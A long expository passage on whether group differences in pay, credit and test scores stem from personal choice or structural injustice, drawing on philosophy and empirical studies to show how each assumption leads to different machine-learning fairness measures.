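Equal innate potential is an assumption. John Stuart Mill noted in 1869 that we cannot tell how much women and men differ by nature, because no society has been without norms for how each should behave. Gheaus (2016), in *Gender and Distributive Justice*, thinks the question will probably never have a precise answer. She adds that inborn differences, if they exist, would be unlikely to explain the full gap. Even if men had more innate mathematical ability on average, that could explain only part of their dominance in computer science.

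Potential must also include inclination, because two groups could be equally capable of becoming engineers while one had less interest in engineering from birth. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to assume that the groups start with similar inclinations as well as similar abilities, which is a stronger claim and even harder to check.

Luck egalitarians do not need this premise. Gheaus argues that people are no more responsible for an inborn desire than for one that comes from their upbringing. If women were born with a stronger wish to look after children, the cause would still lie outside their control, and choice would still not be the whole explanation. Rawls's theory, however, allows some inequalities that reflect inborn talents and motivations, so a Rawlsian needs to know whether the groups began alike. Anyone who wants to show that society, not nature, produced the gap also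 needs to know this.

According to Anderson, Arneson says that choosing responsibly takes foresight, perseverance and self-confidence, which people owe partly to their genes and partly to decent parents. If so, two people can make the same bad decision without being equally responsible for it. Roemer tries to allow for this with his ranking method, which compares people with others from similar circumstances.

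### Whether a group can be responsible

Something outside people's control can explain a difference between groups even when each person is responsible for their own choices. Suppose people in a seaside town spend more on surfboards than people in an inland town. The sea's location explains the difference, and nobody in either town controls it. But each surfer chose to buy a board and so has little reason to complain about what it cost.

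The surfers have no grounds for complaint because the sea adds to their options and removes none. A woman whose employer pays her less than her male colleagues is in a different position because her options are worse than theirs. Whether an inequality is justified therefore depends on how an outside cause affects people's options, and very little on whether such a cause exists.

"Outside its members' control" is also ambiguous, because it could mean outside the control of each member or of all of them together. Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes these meanings with an example about two farmers, Adam and Betty. The table shows what they get, in units of whatever matters for equality. Their neighbour Charles gets 100 no matter what he does.

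| | Betty cooperates | Betty works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adam cooperates | 100 each | Adam 90, Betty 110 |
| Adam works alone | Adam 110, Betty 90 | 95 each |

Adam and Betty both work alone, so they end up with 95 each, while Charles has 100. Neither could have caught up with Charles by choosing differently alone, since whoever cooperated while the other worked alone would have had only 90. But if both had cooperated, they could have had 100 each. If they knew this and cooperation was easy, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks they have a weaker claim to help than two people who also have 95 and could have done nothing about it.

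The reverse can happen too. In another of his examples, Eric and Fred each have 90 while Doris has 100. A treasure washes ashore that would bring either man up to 100, but they cannot share it, and both are too lazy to pick it up. Either could have had as much as Doris, so each is worse off through his own choice. But their average would have been below hers whatever they did. Similarly, in a labour market with few good jobs, any one worker may be able to get one although most cannot.

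Millions of women cannot coordinate as the two farmers Adam and Betty can, and employers and husbands help to maintain the arrangement in which women do most of the childcare. This counts against using the farmers' case to argue that women as a group have chosen the result because they could together refuse. Lippert-Rasmussen's own qualifications also count against that argument. He suggests that people who tried to cooperate, or who would have found it unreasonably hard, should keep their claim to equality, and he notes that in a very large group one person almost never affects whether the rest cooperate. So for groups as large as those that banks and employers compare, the premise is usually true of individuals, and it is seldom reasonable to blame the group.

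### Unchosen causes that may not be unjust

The gap may not be unjust even if choice cannot fully explain it. Concluding that it is unjust requires the further premise that nobody should be worse off because of something they did not choose, which luck egalitarians accept but Rawls and Nozick do not.

Hertweck and colleagues use bedtime stories to illustrate the problem. Reading to children may raise their IQ scores, and for historical and cultural reasons the habit may be more common in some cultures than in others. Children from those cultures would then do better on tests, although they did not choose to have parents who read to them. The philosopher Andrew Mason holds that inequality from this source is never unjust. If he is right, a difference between groups can be fair even though the children did not choose its cause.

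A luck egalitarian has to disagree, but does not have to stop parents from reading to their children. Eyal stresses that for most luck egalitarians an injustice gives the state a reason to act, which other reasons can outweigh. The value of family life could be one of those reasons. This seems better than Mason's answer from the point of view of the child who heard no stories, since they did nothing to deserve a lower score. The example also assumes that the parents were free to read. If some of them work night shifts or cannot afford books, the cause is partly economic, and calling it cultural would hide that.

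The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that mild preferences can separate two groups almost completely. Imagine a neighbourhood of 100 homes, with 50 green households and 50 orange ones. One green household will leave if the green share falls below 50%, another if it falls below 49%, and so on down to the most easy-going, which will leave only if it falls below 1%. At first they are all content. Then the most easy-going household moves away for a job, and an orange household takes its place. The green share is now 49%, so the household with the 50% limit leaves. If another orange household moves in, the share drops to 48% and the next green household leaves. This continues until no green households remain, even though their average limit was only about 25%.

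Hertweck and colleagues use Schelling's model to show that groups could live apart without any injustice. Each household in the model chooses to move, but none chooses a neighbourhood without green residents or can control what the others do. Hertweck and colleagues also cite a history of the ordinances by which Baltimore segregated its housing between 1910 and 1913, so they do not suggest that real segregation usually arises without injustice. Even when it does, it can lead to unfairness later. If the orange district ends up with better schools, children in the green district will have worse chances because of moves they had no part in.

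The economist Thomas Sowell makes a broader case in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018). He argues that unequal outcomes are normal even where nobody discriminates. Groups differ in average age, in where they live and in the skills their ancestors passed on. Even within one family, firstborn children tend to do better on tests than their younger siblings. Success also often depends on several things at once, which magnifies small differences. Suppose a career requires five things, and two in three members of one group have each of them, independently of the others. The share with all five is

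$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 13\%.$$

In another group, three in five people meet each of the five requirements, and only about 8% meet all five. The groups differ by less than seven percentage points on each requirement, yet the share of people who qualify is about 70% higher in the first group.

Sowell gives a good reason not to infer that an employer discriminates just because it hires from two groups at different rates. He also weakens Phillips's case for using outcomes as an indicator of equal opportunity. But he offers little support for the choice explanation. Nobody chooses their age, their birth order or their ancestors' trade, so most of the causes he cites are outside people's control, as the argument from equal potential predicts. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the requirements are fair. If one requirement is a good local school, families who cannot afford to live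 near one may suffer what Young called structural injustice, even if every employer treats applicants impartially.

### What the choice costs

Suppose that women and men did make different choices entirely because they wanted different things. Gheaus argues that this still could not justify the gap by itself, because institutions determine what each choice costs. In the simplest case, where a decision costs everyone who makes it the same amount $c$, the average gap it creates between two groups is

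$$\text{gap} = (p_A - p_B) \times c,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of each group who make that decision. If half of mothers and a tenth of fathers work part-time, and part-time work costs a person \$10,000 a year, the average gap is \$4,000. If employers gave part-timers better pay and the cost fell to \$5,000, the gap would be \$2,000, although nobody had chosen differently. People's preferences might explain why the shares differ, but they would not explain why part-time work costs so much.

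Occupational preferences raise the same issue. Jobs that mostly women do tend to pay less. A working-class woman who would like to work in construction may expect so much hostility there that she becomes a cleaner instead. Even if she preferred cleaning, Gheaus would still ask why construction pays more. One possible defence is that the traditional division of labour is fair overall because men also lose by it, for example by spending less time with their children and receiving less sympathy as victims of violence. Gheaus replies that this defence would succeed only if the burdens were equal overall and the division were necessary to give everyone an equal chance of the best possible life. She doubts that either is true.

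The distinction between a choice and the disadvantage that follows from it also applies to religious belief. Members of a religion that forbids paying interest might rarely borrow and so have short credit histories. A landlord who relies on credit scores would turn many of them away. The members hold this belief sincerely and do not regard it as bad luck, so Dworkin would have good reason to treat it as their responsibility. But they did not decide that landlords should treat a lack of debts as a warning sign. If they pay their rent as reliably as everyone else, the landlord's rule also shows measurement bias.

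### Preferences formed under constraint

Some choices seem free only because we ignore the conditions under which people made them. Ann Cudd, whose work Haslanger drew on for the story of Larry and Lisa, argued in "Oppression by Choice" (1994) that women can choose rationally from the options they have and still help to maintain their own oppression. For Cudd, institutions coerce a group when they unfairly limit its choices compared with those of other groups. Someone who accepts this definition but thinks women's lower wages are fair will not agree that those wages coerce anyone, so Cudd needs a separate argument that women's options are unfair.

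Clare Chambers's *Sex, Culture, and Justice: The Limits of Choice* (2008) also considers how people come to want what they choose. Chambers argues that a choice does not justify an inequality if it leaves the people who make it worse off than others and if society presses their group in particular to make it. In earlier work, which Gheaus discusses, Chambers applied this kind of reasoning to breast implants. She argued that if women want them because of norms about how women should look, a government cannot cite women's autonomy as a reason to leave the practice alone.

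Critics object that this denies women's agency. Social influence shapes everyone's preferences, including those of men whose parents and schools taught them to compete. If such influence destroys autonomy, then nobody is autonomous, and a theory on which it destroys only women's autonomy is insulting in the way Anderson thought luck egalitarians were when they told citizens they were "too stupid to run their lives". Chambers can partly answer this, because her conditions concern the pressure on women and the harm they suffer, not their intelligence. But someone still has to judge when pressure is strong enough to discount what a woman says she wants.

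Gheaus finds it debatable whether gender norms weaken autonomy enough to justify interfering with people's choices. She prefers to object to the burdens the norms impose, and she cites Mason in support. A woman may decide autonomously to have and raise children, even if her upbringing influenced her, and it can still be unfair that she has to give up her career to do it. This objection is more convincing than claiming that she did not really choose. It also applies to a woman who would like to work in construction but expects hostility there, since men do not face that burden.

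This approach also avoids prying into people's private lives. Anderson objects to policies that make people prove their misfortune was not their own fault, because proving it can be humiliating. A bank that tried to work out which late payments its customers had freely chosen would have to ask about their marriages, illnesses and childhoods. Comparing the wages, prices and loan terms that different groups face doesn't require these questions.

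## Evidence on where feature differences come from

To test the choice and structural explanations, researchers have looked at whether women and men earn the same at some companies and public bodies that pay everyone by the same rules. Nobody can run the test on a whole society by giving everyone the same options.

### Equal pay rules and unequal pay

Uber pays its drivers by a formula that ignores their sex. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million of its American drivers and still found a gap of roughly 7% between men's and women's earnings. Three differences explained the whole gap. Men had more experience on the platform, so they knew better when and where fares were high. Men and women worked in different places. Men also drove faster, so they completed more trips in the same time.

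All three are things that drivers do, and no manager decides what any driver earns. This looks like strong evidence for the choice explanation, but it doesn't explain why the women had less experience. Trip records cannot show whether a woman stopped driving because she disliked the work or had children to collect. An earlier version of the study attributed the difference in location to drivers' preferences, and the published version attributes it to "preferences and constraints". The published wording is better because a driver who stays near home to be back by three o'clock may not particularly like driving there.

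Bolotnyy and Emanuel (2021), in *Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?*, had much more information about the options people had. They studied 3,011 full-time bus and train operators in the Boston area from 2011 to 2017, about 30% of them women. A union contract sets the hourly wage, and seniority alone determines who gets first pick of routes, shifts, holidays and overtime. A man and a woman with the same seniority in the same garage therefore choose from the same list. Men earned \$1,447 a week on average and women \$160 less, a gap of 11%.

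The gap came from overtime, which pays one and a half times the normal wage, and from unpaid leave. Each week men worked 1.5 more hours of overtime than women and took 1.3 fewer hours of unpaid leave. How far ahead the operators knew about the overtime made a large difference:

| | Men who accept | Women who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime planned up to three months ahead | 34.6% | 30.2% |
| Overtime offered at short notice | 9.5% | 5.2% |

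The contrast was sharpest among unmarried operators with dependents, where women worked about 6% fewer hours of planned overtime than men but about 60% fewer hours of short-notice overtime. Parents can arrange childcare more easily when they know about a shift in advance. If women were simply less interested in extra money, they should have turned down both kinds of overtime about equally.

That still does not prove that childcare is the cause. Women could simply be more likely to prefer a predictable schedule. The gap was 10% even among operators without dependents. But Bolotnyy and Emanuel inferred dependents from tax forms, which can miss an ailing parent or a grandchild and do not show who looks after a sick child. They say they cannot fully determine whether preferences or constraints at home led to the operators' decisions. Their sample may also understate the problem, because applicants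 had to be available at any hour of any day, which gave people with heavy duties at home a reason not to apply.

Two rule changes show how much the gap depended on the employer. Until July 2017, operators earned overtime for any hours beyond eight in a day, so someone could take Monday off unpaid, work a double shift on Tuesday and lose little or no pay. Men did this more than women. In March 2016 the transit authority made unpaid family and medical leave harder to get, and in July 2017 it began to pay overtime only after 40 hours in a week. The gap fell from 12% to 9% after the first change and to 6% after the second. There was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed, but the operators' preferences are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

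The smaller gap did not make women better off. Their unexcused absences, which can lead to suspension or dismissal, rose from about 2 hours a quarter to 16, while men's rose from 2 to about 6. Because the rule had changed which absences counted as excused, a model that used unexcused absences to predict reliability would have rated women far less reliable than before, even though their total leave had fallen.

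### What happens when a regression includes choices

Researchers often account for a gap with a regression, which estimates how an outcome such as pay varies with each recorded fact while the others stay fixed. If the gap disappears once working hours are held fixed, that does not establish that hours, and therefore choice, explain it. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose full-time work pays \$40,000 and part-time work pays \$20,000, whoever does it. Of the people who have affordable childcare, 90% work full-time. Of those who lack it, 40% do. In group A, 80% of people have childcare, and in group B only 20% do. The shares who work full-time are then

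$$A: \; 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80 \qquad B: \; 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50$$

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have affordable childcare | 80% | 20% |
| Work full-time | 80% | 50% |
| Average pay | \$36,000 | \$30,000 |

The \$6,000 gap disappears when hours are held fixed, because full-timers earn \$40,000 and part-timers earn \$20,000 in both groups. An analyst could report that hours account for all of the gap. If the analyst adds childcare to the same regression, its estimated effect is zero, because childcare affects pay only through hours. But if group B had as much childcare as group A, 80% of its members would work full-time and the gap would close.

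Suppose instead that everybody has childcare, and that 80% of group A and 50% of group B want to work full-time. Hours and pay are the same as before, so a regression of pay on group and hours gives the same result. This time, extra childcare would change nothing. An employer whose files contain only hours and pay cannot tell which situation it is in.

Statisticians call hours a *mediator* in the childcare case because they lie on the path from cause to outcome. Holding a mediator fixed removes the effect that passes through it. The same difficulty arose in the dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the gap between women and men depended on whether analysts held applicants' choice of department fixed.

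Bakker and colleagues surveyed 754 Americans aged 22 to 30 about payday loans, pawn shops and other expensive ways to borrow. Controlling for the use of these services more than halved the gaps in repayment by race, parental background and hometown. But people with bad credit records often cannot borrow more cheaply, so going to a pawnbroker may be a result of late payments rather than a choice that leads to them. Bakker and colleagues give a similar warning about the money that people lend or give to friends and relatives. Black respondents and those from poorer families received more requests for help, and controlling for this narrowed the gaps, but the number of requests may partly reflect how short of money everyone around them was.

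Holding a choice fixed can also distort the comparison between the people who made it. In the childcare example, members of group B who work full-time without childcare may be unusually determined. If determination raises pay, we would expect them to earn more than the average full-timer in group A. An employer that underpaid group B could then appear to pay both groups equally.

People who favour structural explanations face the same problem in reverse. The gap may shrink when they add neighbourhood or income to a regression, but people have some say in where they live and how much they earn, so the part of the gap these variables explain may partly reflect choice.

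### The same group in different places

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, want fairness researchers to measure circumstances directly instead of only comparing groups by race or sex. They define a *social determinant* as a variable that meets three conditions:

- It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, and has the same value for everyone there.
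- Social forces such as public investment or policy do much to shape how it varies between contexts.
- If it is an average over people, the boundaries of the context do not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postal district meets all three conditions. An applicant's race fails the first because it belongs to the individual. The district's zip code fails the second because it is only a label, which a government cannot improve the way it can improve schools. The racial make-up of districts on the old American "redlining" maps fails the third because the district boundaries followed the race of the residents.

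People of the same race and sex can live in very different social conditions. Tang and colleagues combined 2023 census data for California with an index that ranks areas by socio-economic deprivation. African American women had a median annual income of \$38,000 in areas of low deprivation, \$23,800 in the middle category and \$18,800 in areas of high deprivation. A model that compared African American women only with other groups would miss these differences among them.

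These incomes do not show that living in a deprived area makes women poorer, because a woman who gets a better job may move somewhere more expensive. The comparison is also somewhat circular, since an area counts as deprived partly because its residents are poor.

Tang and colleagues' medical example is less open to this objection. They used about 54,000 breast-screening records from 2012 to 2022, taken from a healthcare system with many hospitals and clinics. White women in the poorer areas had their first screening later than White women in the richer ones, by more than three years on average and by nearly five years at the median. The screening guideline cannot explain this gap, because the system uses the same one in every area it serves. The gap might be due to distance from a clinic, poor transport or difficulty getting time off work, but it might also be due to differences in the women's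 ages or in how they felt about screening. Tang and colleagues used the records to simulate what earlier screening would achieve, and they warn readers not to treat the results as causal claims about structural barriers.

A woman may have her first screening late because the nearest clinic is an hour away, so a model that treats the delay as a sign of carelessness could be wrong about her. An employer who reads a career break as a lack of commitment could make the same mistake. Finding out whether distance causes late screening would require bringing a clinic closer or moving the women.

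### A lottery for better neighbourhoods

Between 1994 and 1998, the American government's Moving to Opportunity experiment enrolled 4,604 families with children who lived in public or subsidised housing in very poor parts of five cities. A lottery divided them into three groups. The first group received advice on moving and a voucher towards private rent, which for the first year they could use only in areas where fewer than 10% of people were poor. The second group received an ordinary housing voucher, and the control group received no voucher. Because the assignment was random, the three groups should have had similar abilities and preferences on average.

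In early results, adults who moved felt better and were healthier, but they did not earn more. In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) used tax records to measure the children's earnings once more of them had grown up. Children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery, and whose families won the restricted voucher, earned \$1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than children in the control group. About 48% of those families had used the voucher. For the children who moved, the estimated gain was \$3,477 a year, or 31% of the control group's average income of \$11,270. They were also more likely to go to college.

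Children who were 13 or older gained nothing, and may have lost a little, perhaps because moving in adolescence separated them from their friends. The effect on adults' earnings was again close to zero. Chetty and colleagues think the benefit builds up with each year that a child spends in a better area. The experiment cannot prove this, because children who moved earlier also spent longer in the new area, and they may have done better because they found the move less disruptive.

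The lottery gives much better evidence of a structural cause than any regression on neighbourhood could, because luck determined who got the offer and an eight-year-old does not choose where to live. Parents' choices also affected their children's later incomes. Families with the ordinary voucher could have moved to the same places as families with the restricted one, but most of those who used it did not, and their children gained about half as much. Their parents' influence gives no reason to hold the children responsible for those incomes.

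All the families in the experiment were poor, so it cannot show how much of the gap between rich and poor, or between Black and white Americans, comes from neighbourhoods. It also does not show which features of the better areas helped.

In *Do Neighborhoods Affect the Credit Market Decisions of Low-Income Borrowers?*, Miller and Soo (2021) looked at the same families' credit records. People whose families had to move to the lowest-poverty areas when they were young children had higher credit scores as adults and used more credit. Childhood address therefore affected a feature that lenders use. The results for people who moved as adults were less consistent. Better neighbourhoods reduced their overdue debts, but only in the group that was free to choose where to live.

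### Why some groups pay their bills late

Bakker and colleagues also asked why late payments are much more common in some groups than in others. Among 30-year-olds, serious late payments are most often on household bills, such as phone or electricity bills, that have gone to a debt collector. Medical bills come next, ahead of credit cards, student loans and car loans.

Lack of money is the obvious explanation. Bakker and colleagues ranked people in their twenties by income on a scale from 0 to 100. Each extra point went with a 0.35-point lower chance of a serious late payment. White people ranked about 16 points above Black people on average, so income accounts for

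$$0.35 \times 16 = 5.6$$

points of a 37-point gap in late payment, or about 15%. Allowing for 100,000 possible paths that a person's income might take over five years raised the share only to 19%. Adding wealth, for a sample of about 7,200 people, raised it to 33%. Even among people who earned more than \$300,000 in each of five years, Black borrowers were 37 points more likely than white borrowers to have paid seriously late.

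Bakker and colleagues regard these shares as upper limits and conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of the gaps by race, parental income and hometown. People with high incomes also tend to have more education and better health cover, which may themselves help people pay on time. Leaving these factors out of a regression attributes their effect to income. Bakker and colleagues also cite a supporting experiment in which giving people \$1,000 a month for three years did not significantly reduce late payments.

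The upper limit is uncertain. People misreport their wealth in surveys, which makes wealth look less important than it is. Annual income figures don't show months when income was low, and the data describe people in their twenties. When Bakker and colleagues looked at the same people's late payments between 2016 and 2020, income since 2004 accounted for 36% of the gap between Black and white borrowers and 45% of the gap between borrowers with lower-income and higher-income parents.

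Bakker and colleagues' study of families who moved is evidence against attributing the remaining two-thirds to choice, as someone who thinks of structure mainly as money might. The study took people born between 1978 and 1985 whose families had moved from one county to another exactly once, and compared those who moved at different ages. When one county's on-time payment rate was ten points higher than another's, each extra year of growing up in the county with the higher rate raised a child's own chance of paying on time by about 0.2 points. The effect continued until the early twenties and had stopped by about 25. Over a whole childhood, it came to about 52% of the difference between the two counties.

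These families chose where to move, so more careful parents might have moved to better places earlier. Two checks make this explanation less likely. The age pattern did not appear among families who moved before the child was born. And when a family moved with two children to a county with better repayment, the younger child was more likely than the older one to pay on time as an adult, by an amount proportional to their age gap. This sibling comparison gave an estimate of 50%.

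Higher income accounted for only about a tenth of the benefit, and growing up in a county with good repayment helped even people who ended up in the lowest-earning quarter. The 52% applies to differences between hometowns, however, and the evidence on race is more tentative. Black and white children who grew up in places with a smaller racial gap in repayment tended to have a smaller repayment gap as adults, but this does not establish how much of the national gap childhood explains.

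It is also unclear what children pick up. Bakker and colleagues found that holding knowledge of interest, inflation and investment risk fixed reduced the gap between Black and white young adults in one survey only from 18.5 points to 17.7. Repayment was better in counties where poorer children had more friends from richer families, though this is only a correlation. Children also seem to learn specific habits. People in North Texas are unusually likely to fall behind on car loans, and those who spent more of their childhood in places like this were more likely to fall behind on car loans, not just on debts in general.

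Bakker and colleagues suggest that culture explains part of the gap between counties. By culture they mean habits and strategies that people learn as children, partly in response to the resources around them. This explanation doesn't fit neatly under either structural injustice or personal choice. An adult who ignores a phone bill has made a decision, and may have had the money to pay. But nobody chooses the county where they learn how to treat bills, so the gap does not come from choice alone.

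Whether a group difference in payment habits is unjust depends on where the habits came from. Their origin may be innocent, like the bedtime stories that Hertweck and colleagues discuss, or it may be an injustice. Bakker and colleagues mention the Freedman's Savings Bank, founded for formerly enslaved Americans, whose failure in 1874 may have affected how later generations dealt with banks. They stress that this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, some people pay late today partly because a bank lost their ancestors' savings, and their credit files look the same as those of people who were careless.

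## How each assumption leads to a different fairness measure

Records rarely show why people paid late or did badly in an exam, so anyone who builds a model from them has to make an assumption about the reasons. Binns argues that this assumption should determine the choice of fairness measure, and that it matters much less whether the measure compares individuals or groups.

His main example is a college whose applicants from group A have lower SAT scores and graduation rates than those from group B. The admissions panel might decide that the gap comes mostly from personal choices, such as members of group B studying harder and spending more time on their applications. The panel can then treat two applicants as similar if they have the same score, or require equal calibration, which allows different admission rates as long as applicants with the same prediction are equally likely to graduate.

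Alternatively, the panel might decide that members of group A face more adversity, which lowers their scores by 100 points on average. It can then adjust its measure of similarity, so that an applicant from A with 1500 points counts as similar to an applicant from B with 1600. Or it can require statistical parity and admit the same share of each group.

| Assumed source of the gap | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
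|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted similarity | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

Binns wanted to show that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. People often object to statistical parity on behalf of a rejected applicant who had a higher score than someone the college admitted. But adjusted similarity, a form of individual fairness, leads to the same complaint. The rejected applicant is really disputing the panel's explanation of the gap.

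### A college with 332 places

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group. Their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 1000 in group A and 1100 in group B, and a standard deviation of 200 in both. If the college admits everyone who scores at least 1250, the number it admits from a group with average $m$ is

$$1000 \times \left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1250 - m}{200}\right)\right],$$

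where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its average. The cut-off is 1.25 standard deviations above group A's average but only 0.75 above group B's. The college therefore admits 10.6% of A and 22.7% of B, or about 106 and 227 people.

That fills about 332 places. If the college keeps the number of places fixed but gives every applicant from A extra points, more of them will pass the cut-off, so the college has to raise it.

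| Points credited to A | Score needed from A | Score needed from B | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1250 | 1250 | 106 | 227 |
| 50 | 1220 | 1270 | 135 | 197 |
| 100 | 1194 | 1294 | 166 | 166 |

A credit of 100 points makes up the whole difference in averages. The two bell curves then coincide, so every cut-off admits the same share of each group, which is statistical parity. An applicant from B with 1280 points gets a place if the credit is 0 or 50, and an applicant from A with 1200 points gets one only if the credit is 100.

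In this example, adjusted similarity and statistical parity lead to the same decisions, but only because scores are equally spread out in both groups. If group A had a standard deviation of 150, fewer of its members would score far above its average. A 100-point credit would then give group A about 132 of the 332 places and group B about 201. The panel would have to choose between the two measures, even though Binns's table pairs both with the same assumption.

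The two measures for the choice explanation can differ much more. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) proved that predictive parity, which is roughly equal calibration for a yes-or-no decision, allows almost any gap between groups. Suppose a college has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 600 from group A and 800 from group B would graduate. It admits 10 people from A, 8 of whom would graduate, and 990 from B, 794 of whom would graduate. In both groups, about 80% of those admitted would graduate, and about 60% of those rejected would have graduated. The college satisfies predictive parity even though it rejects 592 people from A who would have graduated.

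A college can satisfy calibration while judging almost everyone by their group. Unadjusted similarity rules this out, because it requires the college to give two people with the same score a similar chance. A panel that believes the choice explanation should therefore not rely on calibration alone.

### Accurate scores and fair scores

Friedler and colleagues had earlier contrasted two assumptions about records. *What You See Is What You Get* means that the records are accurate. In their formal version, the recorded difference between any two people, $d_{\text{rec}}$, is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the real difference, $d_{\text{real}}$:

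$$|d_{\text{real}}(p,q) - d_{\text{rec}}(p,q)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all people } p \text{ and } q$$

*We're All Equal* is the assumption that the groups' real abilities have nearly the same distribution, even if their records differ. In the college example, the 100-point gap reflects a real difference in ability under the first assumption and an error in the records under the second.

If the records accurately reflect ability, a college that treats applicants with similar scores alike also treats applicants with similar abilities alike. But a yes-or-no decision needs a cutoff, which can separate an applicant with 1249 points from one with 1251. Equal admission rates keep the decision from creating a difference between equally able groups, but they put the abler group at a disadvantage if the groups' abilities differ.

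Binns calls these two assumptions "equivalent" to his contrast between personal choice and unjust structures. They are not equivalent, because the accuracy of a score is a separate matter from the reason for it. Hertweck and colleagues make this clear with their distinction between measurement bias (in the records) and life's bias (in the abilities themselves). Here are three possible reasons for group A's lower scores:

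| Why group A scores 100 points lower | Accurate scores? | Assumption about the records | Assumption about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its members choose to study less | Yes | What You See Is What You Get | Personal choice |
| Its schools get unjustly little money | Yes | What You See Is What You Get | Unjust structures |
| A scanner misreads answer sheets from its region | No | We're All Equal | Neither |

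Underfunded schools are an unjust structure, but the low scores they lead to can be accurate. A faulty scanner makes scores inaccurate, and neither personal choice nor structural injustice causes the error.

Friedler and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion. They allowed a second reading of We're All Equal, in which the groups differ in ability but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the difference is caused by something like a bad local school. Binns's comparison works under that reading. Friedler and colleagues used one name for both readings because the mathematical outcome is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that this hides the stage at which the groups began to differ, and they distinguish between groups that are equally able now and groups that had equal potential at birth.

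A credit of 100 points selects the same 332 people whatever caused the gap, but how they do later depends on the cause. If the scanner was at fault, a student from A with 1200 points should do as well as a student from B with 1300, so the adjusted score is equally calibrated and the original was not. Statistical parity, equal calibration and equalised odds can then all hold together, because the groups are equally able. If underfunded schools were the cause, a student from A with 1200 points will do about as well as a student from B with 1200, and the credit makes the score less well calibrated. Equal calibration can therefore require the same adjustment for a measurement problem that Binns's table pairs with unjust structures.

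The college could therefore check whether the test was accurate by comparing its students' grades, as long as the grades are not biased too. It could not tell from the grades whether group A's low scores came from bad schools or from choice, since the test is accurate in both cases. How much this matters depends on the college's goals. Friedler and colleagues point out that one college might want the applicants who have achieved most by the time they apply, another might want those with the most innate potential, and a third might want to even out differences in social class. A college that wants achievement has no reason to correct an accurate score, even if bad schools lowered it.

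Even a proven measurement error does not always justify the same credit for everyone. Suppose the scanner took 300 points from a third of group A's applicants and none from the rest. The average loss would still be 100 points, but giving everyone in the group 100 points would leave the affected applicants 200 points short and help people who had lost nothing. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2023) gives a medical example in which a disease is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one, so doctors miss more cases there. If a hospital had to treat equal shares of both groups, it would have to give more people in that group a drug with severe side effects, without knowing which of them were ill.

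### Comparing people by rank

The economist John Roemer proposed a way to allow for people's circumstances without working out the effect of each one. He groups people with the same circumstances into *types* and measures a person's effort by their rank within their type. A pupil who studies harder than 90% of pupils in a poor district then counts as making the same effort as one who studies harder than 90% of pupils in a rich district. Roemer uses rank because, in his view, nobody is responsible for how hard people of their type generally work.

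*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four job applicants, with years of education as the measure of effort. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. An employer who compares the years directly will treat Alice and Bob alike. Roemer's method treats Alice and Ben as equals, because she is the more educated of the two women and he is the more educated of the two men. Under this method, Alice may get a better job than Bob.

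In the college example, an applicant from A with score $x_A$ has the same rank as an applicant from B with score $x_B$ when

$$\frac{x_A - 1000}{200} = \frac{x_B - 1100}{200}, \quad \text{so} \quad x_B = x_A + 100.$$

Ranking people within their groups is therefore the same as crediting group A with 100 points. The college admits everyone who did better than about 83% of their own group, which gives each group 166 places. The match with a 100-point credit depends on the groups' scores being equally spread. But taking everyone above a certain rank admits the same share of each type whatever the shape of the distributions, so Roemer's method, used in this way, always produces statistical parity between types.

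This happens because the method attributes the whole difference between types to circumstances, so choice can explain only differences among people of the same type. Someone who thinks a group can have a lower average for innocent reasons, as the inland town did when it bought fewer surfboards, will find this too generous.

The results also depend on how the college defines the types. Suppose half of group A went to better schools and averages 1080, while the other half averages 920, with a standard deviation of about 183 in each half. If the college treats group A as a single type, about four in five of group A's places will go to the half with better schools. If it treats each half as a type, each will get 83 places. Group B's share is the same either way, so a test for parity between A and B would not detect the difference.

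In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) like Roemer's method because it avoids splitting a person's skill into effort and luck, which they doubt anyone could do. For example, a child born into a circus family has the luck of good teachers. If she also has talent and practises hard, her parents teach her more, which makes her practise even harder. Her skill comes from both luck and effort, and no one can say how much of it she would have had without her family.

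But they also object that the method compares people only with others in similar circumstances, so it gives no guidance on choosing between the top-ranked people from different circumstances. This seems too pessimistic if one accepts Roemer's premise, since equal ranks then mean equal effort. The problem remains for a decision maker who needs something other than effort. A bank has to lend to people who will repay, not to people who would have repaid in better circumstances. Arif Khan and colleagues therefore recommend the ranking for colleges, which exist partly to develop people's abilities, but not for loans.

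### What people answer for

Heidari and colleagues turned this kind of moral assumption into a formula that covers several fairness measures. They suppose that society has already decided which facts about people they can answer for. Each person then deserves a certain benefit, $D$, on the basis of those facts, and gets a benefit, $G$, from the decision. The difference $U = G - D$ is the person's undeserved gain or loss. In the version they attribute to Rawls, a model is fair if people who deserve the same have the same chances of each gain or loss in every group:

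$$P(U \le u \mid A=a, D=d) = P(U \le u \mid A=b, D=d) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } d$$

Different assumptions about what $D$ and $G$ are lead to different fairness measures. As before, $Y$ is the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision.

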